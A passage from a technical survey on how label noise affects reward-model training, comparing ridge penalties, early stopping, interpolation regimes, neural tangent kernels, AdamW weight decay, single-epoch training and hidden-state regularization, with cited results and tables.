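| Filter factors | Exact at the training inputs | Approximate near the true reward, with μ multiplied by p(1 − p) |
| Rate of the ridge penalty, 1 < s ≤ 2 | n^(−2αs/(2αs+1)) | Same exponent, much larger constants |
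| Rate of early stopping, true function in the RKHS | n^(−2α/(2α+1)) | Same exponent, for the average of all steps |
| Early stopping compared with ridge | At most 1.69 times the error | Norm ratio from 0.585 to 3.415, angle at most 45° |
| Stopping time | Computable from σ² and the eigenvalues | Known only up to constants, or dependent on the true reward |
| Training to convergence on separable labels | Finite fit | Margins go to infinity |

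The guarantees about calibration and accuracy also depend on the Bradley-Terry model being right. Suppose annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time. A true margin of 1 then produces the same choice probabilities as a margin of 0.78 would without errors, and a true margin of 5 is compressed to 2.1. The compressed margins between responses A and B and between B and C no longer sum to the one between A and C, so in general no reward function reproduces all of them. The early-stopping bound of Wu and colleagues still applies to the logistic risk relative to the best linear reward, but they give no guarantee that the predicted probabilities are right or that the model orders new pairs correctly.

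## What happens when a model fits every noisy label

Large neural networks can fit training labels that are pure noise. They also often predict well after fitting real data just as closely, including the wrong labels. If fitting the noise did no harm on new inputs, developers would need neither the ridge penalty nor early stopping. The harm depends mainly on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall and on the number of data dimensions relative to the number of labels.

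### Where both methods end

Lowering λ to zero and running gradient descent forever lead to the same function. It passes through every label, which statisticians call interpolation. Many functions in the RKHS do this, and both methods end at the one with the smallest norm, whose coefficients are a = K⁻¹y. (Under the logistic loss there is no such end point, because the margins keep growing.)

At the training inputs, this fit differs from the true function by the label noise, so its squared error averages σ². Elsewhere, the error depends on how far each label's noise affects predictions. With the kernel min(x, x′), the fit connects neighboring labels by straight lines. At a fraction q of the way from one training input to the next, the prediction weights the two labels by 1 − q and q, so its noise has variance ((1 − q)² + q²)σ². This variance averages 2σ²/3 over the gap. More training inputs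 narrow the gaps but don't change this average, so the average squared error never falls below two thirds of the noise variance.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their expected squared error on new labels as n grows. Overfitting is benign if this error falls to σ², the lowest possible value, and tempered if it settles at a finite value above σ². It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, if the model ends up no better than random guessing.

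For kernel regression without a penalty, the eigenvalues determine the outcome.

| Overfitting | Eigenvalues | Error beyond σ² for large n |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Barely fast enough to have a finite sum, such as 1/(j log² j) | Falls to zero |
| Tempered | Power law j^(−2α) | (2α − 1)σ² |
| Catastrophic | At least as fast as j^(−log j), as for the Gaussian kernel | Grows without limit |

In the running example, α = 1 and σ² = 0.25, so interpolation has an excess error of 0.25. The best ridge penalty has a worst-case error of 0.0039, more than 60 times smaller. The formula is approximate because Mallinar and colleagues treat the eigenfunctions' values as random Gaussian numbers. For the kernel min(x, x′), which also has α = 1, the formula gives σ², but the direct calculation gives 2σ²/3.

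Smoother kernels do worse when the model fits every noisy label. A kernel whose eigenvalues fall rapidly contains very little of the fast oscillations a function needs to reach one wrong label and return immediately. To pass through that label, the function has to swing widely over the surrounding inputs.

A small ridge penalty makes all these kernels benign. Mallinar and colleagues add a fixed constant to the diagonal of K, which corresponds to a λ that shrinks as 1/n. With α = 1, the error falls as n^(−1/2), slower than the n^(−2/3) rate for the best λ.

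They illustrated the three outcomes with inputs on a sphere and labels that were pure Gaussian noise, so the correct prediction was zero everywhere. With a Gaussian kernel and a ridge constant of 0.1, the error fell towards zero as the number of training examples, n, grew. Without a ridge, the error leveled off for a Laplace kernel, which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is rounded. For a Gaussian kernel without a ridge, the error eventually increased with n. On higher-dimensional spheres, this increase began at larger n.

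Their neural networks behaved like the Laplace kernel. The researchers flipped some of the labels in two-class image datasets and trained networks to fit every label. As n grew, the test error on clean labels approached a limit roughly equal to the share of flipped labels. With early stopping, it approached zero. On handwritten digits, a small network was benign after a single pass through the data but tempered when trained to interpolation.

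In another experiment, a network had to learn a constant from noisy numbers. Its test error was close to optimal until the training error fell below the noise variance, and then rose. The discrepancy principle would have stopped training at the point where the test error began to rise.

### Why more data does not help in fixed dimension

Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, prove a lower bound without the Gaussian approximation. Interpolation has at least as much variance as any ridge fit, because variance rises as λ falls. For power-law eigenvalues, earlier work had proved that the variance is σ²λ^(−1/(2α))/n up to a constant, but only for λ above about n^(−1/2). Li and colleagues extend this result almost to λ = n^(−2α), where the degrees of freedom approach n and the variance approaches a constant multiple of σ².

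They conclude that, for any ε > 0 and large enough n, the error is at least a constant times σ²n^(−ε). For ε = 0.01, a millionfold increase in n lowers this bound by only 13%. As they point out, the error could still fall toward zero, but more slowly than any power of n. The theorem assumes some noise at every input. Preference data violate this assumption if annotators are unanimous on some pairs.

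*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a constant lower bound that holds for every interpolating function whose norm is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible, whichever algorithm found it. The norm measures a function's roughness by the size of its derivatives up to order k. In the usual case, where the norm squares the derivatives, the bound requires k to be between d/2 and 3d/4, where d is the input dimension.

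The argument is geometric. The n training inputs lie about n^(−1/d) apart. A function with a nearly minimal norm can't be steep enough to return from a wrong label to the truth within a tiny fraction of that distance. Each wrong label makes predictions wrong in a ball around it whose volume is proportional to 1/n. Because the number of wrong labels is proportional to n, these balls together cover a share of the input space that does not shrink as n grows.

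That share can still be very small if d is large, because halving the radius of a ball in ten dimensions divides its volume by 1,024. By Mallinar and colleagues' formula, the Laplace kernel's excess error is about σ²/d, so it also shrinks as d grows.

### How many weak directions can absorb the noise

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, calculate the lowest error that any interpolating linear model can have. This is the error of an ideal model, chosen using the true function but still required to fit every noisy label. With n labels, D features and noise variance σ², the error is of order σ²n/D when D is much larger than n. For Gaussian features, its average is σ²n/(D − n − 1). With 1,000 labels and σ² = 0.25, the average error is 0.25 for 2,000 features, 0.028 for 10,000 and 0.0025 for 100,000. If D grows only in proportion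 to n, the error does not shrink to zero.

To see how extra features can make noise harmless, suppose each input has a few strong features and D very weak ones, with D much larger than n. The weak feature vectors of any two inputs are then almost perpendicular. They add their total variance c to each diagonal entry of K and almost nothing to the other entries. If Kₛ is the kernel matrix of the strong features alone, the interpolating solution is

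a = (Kₛ + cI)⁻¹ y,

which is exactly ridge regression on the strong features with λ = c/n.

A new input's weak features barely overlap with those of the training inputs, so the model's prediction there is close to the ridge prediction. At a training input, the weak features add a narrow spike that moves the prediction to the label. The spikes add at most about σ²n/D to the error at new inputs. In the running example, matching the best penalty, λ = 0.005, would require weak features with a total variance of 5, about three times that of the strong features.

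The same spreading can destroy the signal. If all D features have equal variance, the interpolator with the smallest norm keeps only a share n/D of the true coefficients' squared norm and spreads the rest over features that happen to match the signal on the training inputs. Muthukumar and colleagues call this signal bleed. Interpolation works well only if a few strong directions carry the signal and a great many weak ones absorb the noise.

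Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that two-layer networks learning a constant from partly flipped labels overfit benignly when the input dimension d is at least of order n² log n, where n is the number of labels. For 1,000 labels, that is about seven million dimensions, up to a constant factor. When the input has only one dimension, the same networks show tempered overfitting.

### Very wide networks as kernel methods

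The neural tangent kernel connects these results to neural networks. For two inputs, it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, and it measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at the other. In a very wide network this kernel hardly changes during training, so gradient descent on squared error has the filter factors derived earlier.

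Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Matters*, study networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, of which they train only the first layer. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d-dimensional space. For two inputs at an angle φ, the kernel is

cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π),

which is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.17 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. The eigenvalues fall as j^(−d/(d−1)), so the minimax rate for functions in the RKHS is n^(−d/(2d−1)). This is n^(−2/3) for d = 2 and close to n^(−1/2) for large d.

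Hu and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the error stays above a positive constant if the training time t is below some constant, when the network has barely begun to learn. The same holds if t is above a multiple of log n/μₙ, where μₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of K/n, because the network has then fit even the weakest pattern. With the eigenvalues of the running example, log n/μₙ is about seven million, whereas the best stopping time for the worst case is 126, so the theorem does not locate a good stopping time. For kernel regression, Hu and colleagues show that the stopping rule of Raskutti and colleagues attains the minimax rate, but they leave open whether a similar rule exists for networks of finite width.

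Hu and colleagues can prove more about the L2 penalty. If the network's width is a large enough power of the sample size n, gradient descent with a suitable penalty on the weights attains the minimax rate. The penalty has nearly the same effect as penalizing the RKHS norm, so the fitted values approach those of kernel ridge regression. The proof covers only a limited range of training lengths, though they expect the result to hold for longer training.

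They tested this on 11,272 images of the digits 5 and 8, using −1 and 1 as labels and adding Gaussian noise. With a noise variance of 1, the test error of the unpenalized network began to rise after about 10,000 steps, while the error of the network with a penalty chosen by cross-validation stayed flat up to 50,000 steps. The two networks were about equally accurate at 10,000 steps, so stopping the unpenalized network then would have worked about as well as the penalty.

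When the noise was small, the computed stopping rule applied to the kernel was the least accurate of all the methods. Hu and colleagues suggest a reason: telling a 5 from an 8 requires only a prediction with the correct sign, which small noise rarely changes, but the rule ends training as if the predictions had to match exact values. The same could happen with preferences, since only the sign of the margin determines which response ranks higher.

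### Which regime a reward model might be in

A reward model that fits every label most likely shows tempered overfitting, meaning that the noise lowers its accuracy but not to chance. Kernel regression theory predicts this for power-law eigenvalues, which the neural tangent kernels of networks with rectified linear units have, and the image classifiers of Mallinar and colleagues also showed tempered overfitting. Whether or not the overfitting is tempered, the model's predicted probabilities would be far too extreme.

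Their finding that test error approaches the share of flipped labels can be applied to preference data, though this extrapolates from images to text and from artificial label flips to human disagreement. If two annotators agree on 72% of pairs and all pairs are equally hard, about 17% of labels go against the majority preference. A model that fits every label would then rank about 17% of new pairs against the majority. It would agree with a new annotator only 72% of the time, compared with 83% for a model that always matches the majority.

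One way to test this is to measure how fast the eigenvalues of the model's tangent kernel fall on real preference pairs. If they fell as j^(−1.2), for instance, the formula for squared error would predict an excess of only 0.2σ². Parameter counts can't replace this measurement. A model with billions of parameters has far more gradient features than training pairs, but the extra features make noise harmless only if they contain enough of the total variance.

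The other measurement is what Mallinar and colleagues call a noise profile. To measure it, a developer would flip a known share of the labels, train to convergence on datasets of several sizes, and test on pairs that many people have labeled. If the added error shrinks as the dataset grows, overfitting is benign, and if it levels off, overfitting is tempered. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of at most moderate size and list large models as an open question.

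### Whether networks learn the clean labels first

Early stopping can work only if a network learns the true pattern before it learns the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured which comes first in a network with two hidden layers. They trained it from scratch on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with between 20% and 80% of the labels replaced by a random wrong digit. The table shows averages over ten runs, with accuracy measured against the correct labels.

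| Wrong labels | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch at which the network reproduces 10% of wrong labels | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% |

Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization began around epochs 10 to 12. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network still predicted the correct digit for 96% of the mislabeled images at epoch 5. After 200 epochs, its test error was close to the share of wrong labels, as in the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues.

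Early stopping did not require clean data. When the epoch was chosen by accuracy on 1,000 held-out labels with the same noise, the model scored 0.8 percentage points below its best epoch, compared with 40.3 points below after training to the end. Weight decay of 10^(−4) without early stopping barely helped, leaving the model 39.5 points below. But Baygorrea and Gomes tried only this one strength, whereas Hu and colleagues tuned theirs, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a stronger penalty could do.

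The high noise rates that digit classifiers tolerate do not carry over to preference labels. With ten digits and 80% wrong labels, the correct digit is still the most common label for each kind of image, at 20% against about 9% for each wrong digit. A preference has only two possible labels, so the correct one is the less common one once more than half the labels are wrong.

Small language models can also learn the correct pattern before they memorize wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. After 4,000 steps, the model gave the correct first digit for almost all of the corrupted sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It began to memorize the wrong answers after about step 5,000.

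By the end of training, the model reproduced nearly all the wrong answers in its training data and was still almost perfect on new sums. It seems to have memorized the errors while keeping its method for adding. When Du and colleagues decoded an intermediate layer on the corrupted sums, they found the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. The memorized digit became dominant only in the last layer. This is close to benign overfitting, but the noise rate was low and the task has an exact rule.

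Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero after 112. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible sums, some with random wrong answers, and every training step used the whole set. The networks fit the wrong answers sooner than the correct ones, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong. Accuracy on new sums rose substantially only long after the networks had fit the whole training set, a delay known as grokking.

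Liu and Lu use the direction of the gradient to explain why the model fits the wrong labels faster at first. Early in training, the gradients from the clean and noisy examples partly conflict. The combined step still reduces the loss on both groups, but by more per example in the smaller, noisy group. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because a step that reduces the loss on one batch's wrong labels rarely does the same for the next batch's.

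Liu and Lu's evidence that the effect extends beyond arithmetic is weak. On handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the clean ones after one full-batch step. These rates are about what chance predicts, though Liu and Lu read them as an early advantage for noisy labels. A network that is right on 2.9% of images is wrong on 97.1%, and it will match a randomly chosen wrong digit in one ninth of those cases, or 10.8% overall, without having memorized anything. After the second step, the network matched 46% of the clean labels and 6% of the wrong ones, which is also about what chance predicts.

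In modular addition, chance matches are below 1%, so the memorization is real, and it shows that early stopping is not always safe. Learning the strong patterns first helps only if the true function lies mostly in them. The networks receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, so at the start of training nothing marks 5 and 6 as neighbors. The rule for modular addition is therefore probably spread over weak patterns, and the network can fit individual answers faster than it can find the rule. If training stopped early, the network would have fit some of the noise without learning the rule. Long training with weight decay works better on this task, and with two of the three main optimizers that Liu and Lu tested, stronger weight decay tended to make the network improve on new sums sooner.

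A reward model can learn some preferences earlier than others. A preference for longer answers is probably a strong pattern that it learns within the first steps, while a preference for correct reasoning may be much weaker and compete with the noise. Held-out accuracy shows only the average of the two. To see what early stopping leaves out, a developer would have to track accuracy separately on held-out pairs where the shorter answer is better.

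## Weight decay and short training in fine-tuned language models

Unlike kernel regression, reward model training starts from a pretrained language model, changes the network's features, uses AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, and usually passes through the data only once or twice. At typical settings weight decay hardly changes the result, so most of the protection against label noise has to come from short training.

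### A linear score on frozen features

The theory applies almost exactly if the language model's weights stay fixed and training changes only the reward head, a weight vector w. The reward is then r(u) = wᵀh(u), where h(u) is the last hidden state, a vector of H numbers that the language model computes for the prompt and response u. This is a kernel method with the kernel k(u, v) = h(u)ᵀh(v), and a ridge penalty on w is a ridge penalty on the reward.

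Language models with 8 billion parameters often have H = 4,096 features. The kernel matrix then has at most 4,096 nonzero eigenvalues, so a squared-error fit has at most 4,096 degrees of freedom. With 100,000 pairs, a fitted value absorbs on average at most 4.1% of its own label's noise, even without a penalty or early stopping. The logistic loss is also safer than it would be with more features than pairs. If the labels were random, a linear score with 4,096 features could usually order every pair as labeled for up to about 8,000 pairs, but not many more. With 100,000 pairs and normal rates of human disagreement, the score almost certainly can't fit every label, which keeps the margins finite.

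Unlike in the theorems, the head usually starts at random values instead of zero. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual variance of these values as 1/(H + 1). *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) found that the last hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have a length of about 140 on short statements and point in similar directions. By these figures, the margin between two such texts has a standard deviation of about 0.9 before training begins. Early stopping leaves part of this random margin in place along the weak patterns. Starting the head at zero avoids the problem.

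Frozen features limit the effect of label noise, but they also limit what the model can learn. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared a frozen 2-billion-parameter model with a fine-tuned one. The frozen model had a small nonlinear head, so it was slightly more flexible than a linear score. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, its accuracy was 63.9% after training on 40,000 pairs and 63.8% after 400,000, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.1%. Since ten times the data did not improve the frozen model, its remaining error was probably bias, which neither an L2 penalty nor early stopping can reduce.

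How much a linear score can learn from a language model's representations depends on how the model was pretrained. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay during pretraining makes classes easier to separate with a linear function of the representations. Models pretrained this way also gained more from fine-tuning, sometimes enough to overtake models that had performed better beforehand. Weight decay may therefore matter more when a reward model is pretrained than when it is trained on preferences.

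### What moving features can gain

Fine-tuning changes the hidden states and the kernel they define. As long as the weights move only a little, the network still behaves like a kernel method with its neural tangent kernel, which accounts for small changes to every layer. The gap between frozen and fine-tuned models therefore does not prove that a network can outperform its own tangent kernel.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters: Generalization and Optimization of Neural Nets v.s. their Induced Kernel*, prove that it can. They construct inputs with d coordinates, of which only the first two determine the label. For a positive example, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 and the second is 0. For a negative example, these are swapped. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random signs. The label is therefore the sign of |x₁| − |x₂|, which a network with one hidden layer can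 compute using four rectified linear units, one for each of x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂.

With up to d² samples, every function built from the tangent kernel and the training inputs misclassifies at least a constant share of new inputs, with probability at least 1 − d^(−5). With n samples, the network that minimizes the logistic loss plus a very small L2 penalty has error at most of order √(d/n), so it needs only on the order of d samples. For d = 1,000, up to constant factors, the network needs a thousand samples and the kernel functions need more than a million.

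The kernel fails because it treats all directions alike. Its features are random combinations of all d coordinates, and a function that concentrates on two of them has a very large RKHS norm. On these inputs |x₁| − |x₂| equals x₁² − x₂², a polynomial of degree 2, and Rizzi and colleagues also found d² scaling for learning such polynomials with a fixed kernel. A network can instead align its hidden units with the two useful coordinates. The L2 penalty encourages this because four aligned units can separate the classes with much smaller weights than thousands of random ones.

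The theorem does not show that the penalty protects against label noise. The labels in the construction contain no errors, and the penalty must be close to zero. As the penalty approaches zero, the solution becomes the network with the largest possible margin for its weight size, which fits every label and would also fit any wrong ones. The theorem also concerns the best solution, which training may not reach. For networks of infinite width, Wei, Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent with added noise finds it in a polynomial number of steps.

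Weight decay does not always take a network out of the kernel regime. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) shows that very wide networks trained with noisy gradients and weight decay can still follow kernel-like dynamics, even when the penalty moves the weights far from where they started. We therefore need experiments to determine whether a fine-tuned reward model benefits from features that change during training.

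### How much weight decay shrinks the weights

AdamW divides each weight's smoothed gradient by a running estimate of its typical size and moves the weight by the learning rate η times the result. In a separate operation, it multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay. Over a whole run, decay alone multiplies a weight by approximately

exp(−λ × the sum of the learning rates).

For 3,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.000005, the sum is 0.015. With λ = 0.1, the weights shrink by 0.15%.

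Published recipes give similar figures. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, trained reward models for three tasks with λ = 0.1 and two passes through the data. For question answering they used 102,366 pairs in batches of 64, or about 3,200 steps over both passes. The learning rate peaked at 0.00002 and fell along a cosine curve, so it averaged about 0.00001. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a constant rate of 0.00001, λ = 0.001 and one pass through up to 300,000 pairs. The table assumes one pair per step for their recipe, which overstates the shrinkage if they used larger batches.

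| Training run | Weight decay | Sum of learning rates | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.15% |
| *RED*, question answering | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.3% |
| *RED*, summaries | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.04% |
| *RED*, safety and helpfulness, 1 million pairs | 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.6% |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.001 | at most 3 | at most 0.3% |

*AdaJudge* (2026) combines λ = 0.1 with constant rates between 0.00002 and 0.00004, which gives 0.2% to 0.4% for every 1,000 steps.

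Gradient flow gives a way to compare decay with early stopping. Adding decay λ to gradient flow changes the filter factor at time t to

hⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) · (1 − exp(−t(μⱼ + λ))).

Weight decay lowers each filter factor by at most a fraction λt. If t is the sum of the learning rates, λt equals the shrinkage in the table. In the first example, λ = 0.1 and t = 0.015, so decay would lower each factor by at most 0.15%. Stopping at t = 0.015 acts roughly like a ridge penalty of 1/t = 67, which is 667 times the decay. AdamW is not gradient flow, but the comparison shows how much weaker the effect of decay is than that of early stopping.

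A developer would need λ = 46 to halve the weights during the same run. That would be a bad idea in full fine-tuning, because the decay would also halve the pretrained weights that hold most of the model's information about language.

### What the weights shrink towards

Weight decay pulls every trained weight towards zero. In kernel regression that starts from zero, this shrinks only what the model has learned from the preference labels. In full fine-tuning, the weights start at their pretrained values, so the penalty also shrinks the weights the model needs to process text. A strong penalty would therefore add a large bias unrelated to preferences.

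This changes if the developer trains only low-rank adapters, which keep each pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and add to it a product BA of two narrow matrices, with B usually starting at zero. Decay shrinks B and A, so it moves the network back towards the pretrained model. Developers also tend to train adapters at higher learning rates. With 3,000 steps at an average rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, decay shrinks each narrow matrix by 3% and their product by 6%, which is still a weak effect.

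Even then, the penalty differs from a ridge penalty on the weight change BA, which would be the sum of BA's squared singular values. For a given BA, the smallest possible value of (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)/2 is the sum of the singular values, so penalizing A and B favors weight changes of lower rank.

In full fine-tuning, the closest counterpart to the theorems' ridge penalty is λ times the squared distance from the pretrained weights. If the weights move little, the reward is nearly linear in their change, and this term penalizes the RKHS norm of the change in the reward function. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (2019) studies a penalty of this type, which is closely related to kernel ridge regression and performed about as well as early stopping in experiments.

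### Why AdamW's decay is not a ridge penalty

Even when training is long enough for weight decay to matter, decay in AdamW acts differently from the penalty in ridge regression. Ridge regression training ends where the gradient of the loss for each weight wᵢ balances λwᵢ. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size vᵢ but doesn't divide the decay, so the gradient has to balance λvᵢwᵢ instead. A weight whose gradients are typically ten times as large therefore gets a penalty ten times as strong. Small batches make gradients noisier and vᵢ larger, so the effective penalty also depends on the batch size.

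Multiplying the loss by 10 has the same effect on ridge regression as dividing λ by 10, so the fit follows the labels more closely. AdamW divides the average gradient by an estimate of the gradient's size, so the factor cancels and the result hardly changes.

Reaching this balance would take far longer than any reward model trains. At η = 0.000005 and λ = 0.1, decay needs 2 million steps to shrink a weight to 37% of its value. During a normal run, the gradient moves weights much more than decay does. A typical starting weight in the head is 0.016. Each step, decay changes it by 0.0016 times the learning rate, while a gradient that keeps its sign moves it by about the full learning rate.

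AdamW also weakens the mechanism behind early stopping. Plain gradient descent learns strong patterns first because they have larger gradients. If one weight's gradient is consistently 100 times another's, gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as fast, but AdamW moves both at about the same speed. Once a model fits its labels confidently, the gradient of the logistic loss also shrinks, which slows plain gradient descent. AdamW's normalization cancels much of this shrinkage, so margins can keep growing faster than they would under gradient descent. The filter factors of gradient flow are therefore only a rough guide to what a reward model has learned after a given number of steps.

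### One pass through the data as early stopping

Most developers seem to rely on short training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one epoch (one pass through the data) worked better than longer training for its 72-billion-parameter reward model, which was trained in batches of 256. *RLBFF* (2025) uses one epoch because Bradley-Terry reward models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes one epoch as common practice but cites several recent projects that got strong results with two or more.

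In the first epoch, the model predicts each pair before it has seen that pair's label, so its error is an error on new data, and the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on new pairs. From the second epoch on, the prediction already reflects part of the label's noise, and further steps can fit more of it. The training loss logged during the first epoch is therefore a fair estimate of the test loss, but in later epochs it is too low.

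A model can memorize label noise even in a single pass over the data. Under squared error and plain SGD with learning rate η and batches of b pairs, one step moves the fitted value of a pair by a share ηk₂/b of the distance to its label, where k₂ is the pair's similarity to itself. The model fits the same share of the noise in that label, apart from what later steps undo. A second epoch roughly doubles this share, and so does doubling the learning rate. A developer who doubles the learning rate to make one epoch more effective therefore gives up much of the protection that stopping after one epoch provides.

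The theory of SGD leads to the same conclusion about the total effect. Wu and colleagues show that in linear regression, 1/(ηN) acts as the ridge penalty, where η is the initial step size and N is the number of samples divided by its logarithm. Smaller steps reduce variance and increase bias. On strong patterns, SGD has the same advantage over ridge regression as gradient flow, because its bias shrinks exponentially as ηN grows. *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (2021) shows that SGD with logarithmically more samples is never worse than ridge regression on any individual problem, while on some problems even optimally tuned ridge regression needs quadratically more samples to match SGD.

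At a constant learning rate, one pass through eight times as many pairs divides the implicit penalty by about eight. In the running example with eigenvalues 1/j², the best penalty for functions in the RKHS should fall only to a quarter of its previous value, so the developer should halve the learning rate. The exact factor depends on the eigenvalues, and AdamW may change it further.

Training for one epoch also protects less against label noise when the same error enters several pairs. The question-answering data in *RED* come from rankings of seven responses per prompt. A response ranked too high can appear in up to six pairs, so the model may train on the mistake six times in one pass.

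### Preference training with finitely many steps

Im and Li give a guarantee for short training on noisy preference pairs. They study methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. A response's reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training. DPO applies the logistic loss to the difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair, and the theorem also covers squared and hinge losses.

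In their model, each prompt has a hidden state on a sphere in d dimensions. The hidden states form two clusters around different directions, with half the prompts in each, and the two clusters should receive opposite answers. The parameter γ describes how tight the clusters are, and each label is wrong with probability ε. (They prove nearly the same result for labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model.) Training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value.

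If the clusters are far enough apart and

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N),

where N is the number of samples and C a constant, the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer is, with high probability, at most a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))). For d = 4,096 the exponential is 0.02 at γ = 0.1 and practically zero at γ = 1. The bound does not depend on ε as long as ε stays below the threshold.

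Random flips do so little harm because every example has nearly the same weight in the gradient at the start of training. The model therefore learns the difference between the average hidden states of the two labeled groups. Flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ε, which shortens it without changing its direction. The direction becomes unreliable only when the shortened difference is no larger than the sampling error. The number of samples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so compared with clean labels, training needs 1.6 times as many samples at 10% flipped labels, 4 times as many at 25%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

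Im and Li tested these predictions by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express or reject an attitude, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. They averaged ten runs for each setting. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average hidden states of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart, and the model stayed accurate up to high noise rates. For "desire to remove safety precautions", they were 5.1 apart, and accuracy fell at much lower noise rates. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better on both topics and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and was the least robust. A developer can measure this distance before training to judge how much label noise a dataset can contain before accuracy falls.

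However, this setting is much easier than a typical reward-modeling task. All prompts share the same two possible answers, so the model only has to sort statements into two groups. Pairs of long responses to the same question rarely form such well-separated clusters. The experiments also include no runs trained to convergence, so they do not show how much of the robustness comes from stopping early.

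### Penalties on rewards and hidden states

Because weight decay has so little effect, several groups have added penalties on what the network computes instead of on its weights. The simplest is reward centering, which adds a small multiple of (r(A) + r(B))² to the loss for each pair. The Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the average reward, and centering keeps it near zero. But rewards of 5 and −5 incur no penalty even though their margin is 10, so centering does not directly stop a model from becoming overconfident about a wrong label.

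Hong and colleagues penalize the squared sum of all rewards in a batch, a method they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. They attribute poor generalization to the hidden states, whose lengths become more uneven during training. The reward is wᵀh, where w is the output weight vector and h is the hidden state, so the model can increase a margin by making a hidden state longer, which a penalty on w alone does not prevent. The new term penalizes extreme rewards unless others in the batch offset them, and it reduced the spread of lengths.

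With this penalty, reward models with 8 billion parameters gained more than 5% on the harder tasks of the reward-model benchmark RM-Bench. A policy trained against one of them wrote 40% shorter responses and raised its win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7%. The shorter responses suggest that part of the benefit came from weakening the reward model's preference for length, a systematic error, rather than from fitting less random noise.

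Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, penalizes differences between the reward after each token (word fragment) and the reward at the end of the response. This makes scores for unfinished responses much more meaningful but does not improve scores for finished ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on held-out pairs was 92.6% without the penalty, 92.7% at a weight of 0.01, and 88.3% at 0.1. The labels were unusually predictable, so a penalty had little noise to remove.

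Hidden-state regularization has the best evidence on noisy labels. A randomly initialized reward head can distort pretrained features, so Yang and colleagues keep the original text output layer alongside the reward head and train both on the same hidden states. The loss is a weighted average of the Bradley-Terry loss and a text-generation loss. In the most reliable version, the text-generation loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the chosen responses. The hidden states therefore have to remain useful for generating text as well as for fitting the labels.

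The table compares accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter model. Two common alternatives are label smoothing, which trains towards a probability slightly below 1, and averaging three reward models. The HHH and MT-Bench pairs come from different sources than the training data.

| Method | Training pairs | Same distribution | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
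| Label smoothing | 40,000 | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Average of three models | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Hidden-state regularization | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| No penalty | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Label smoothing | 400,000 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Average of three models | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
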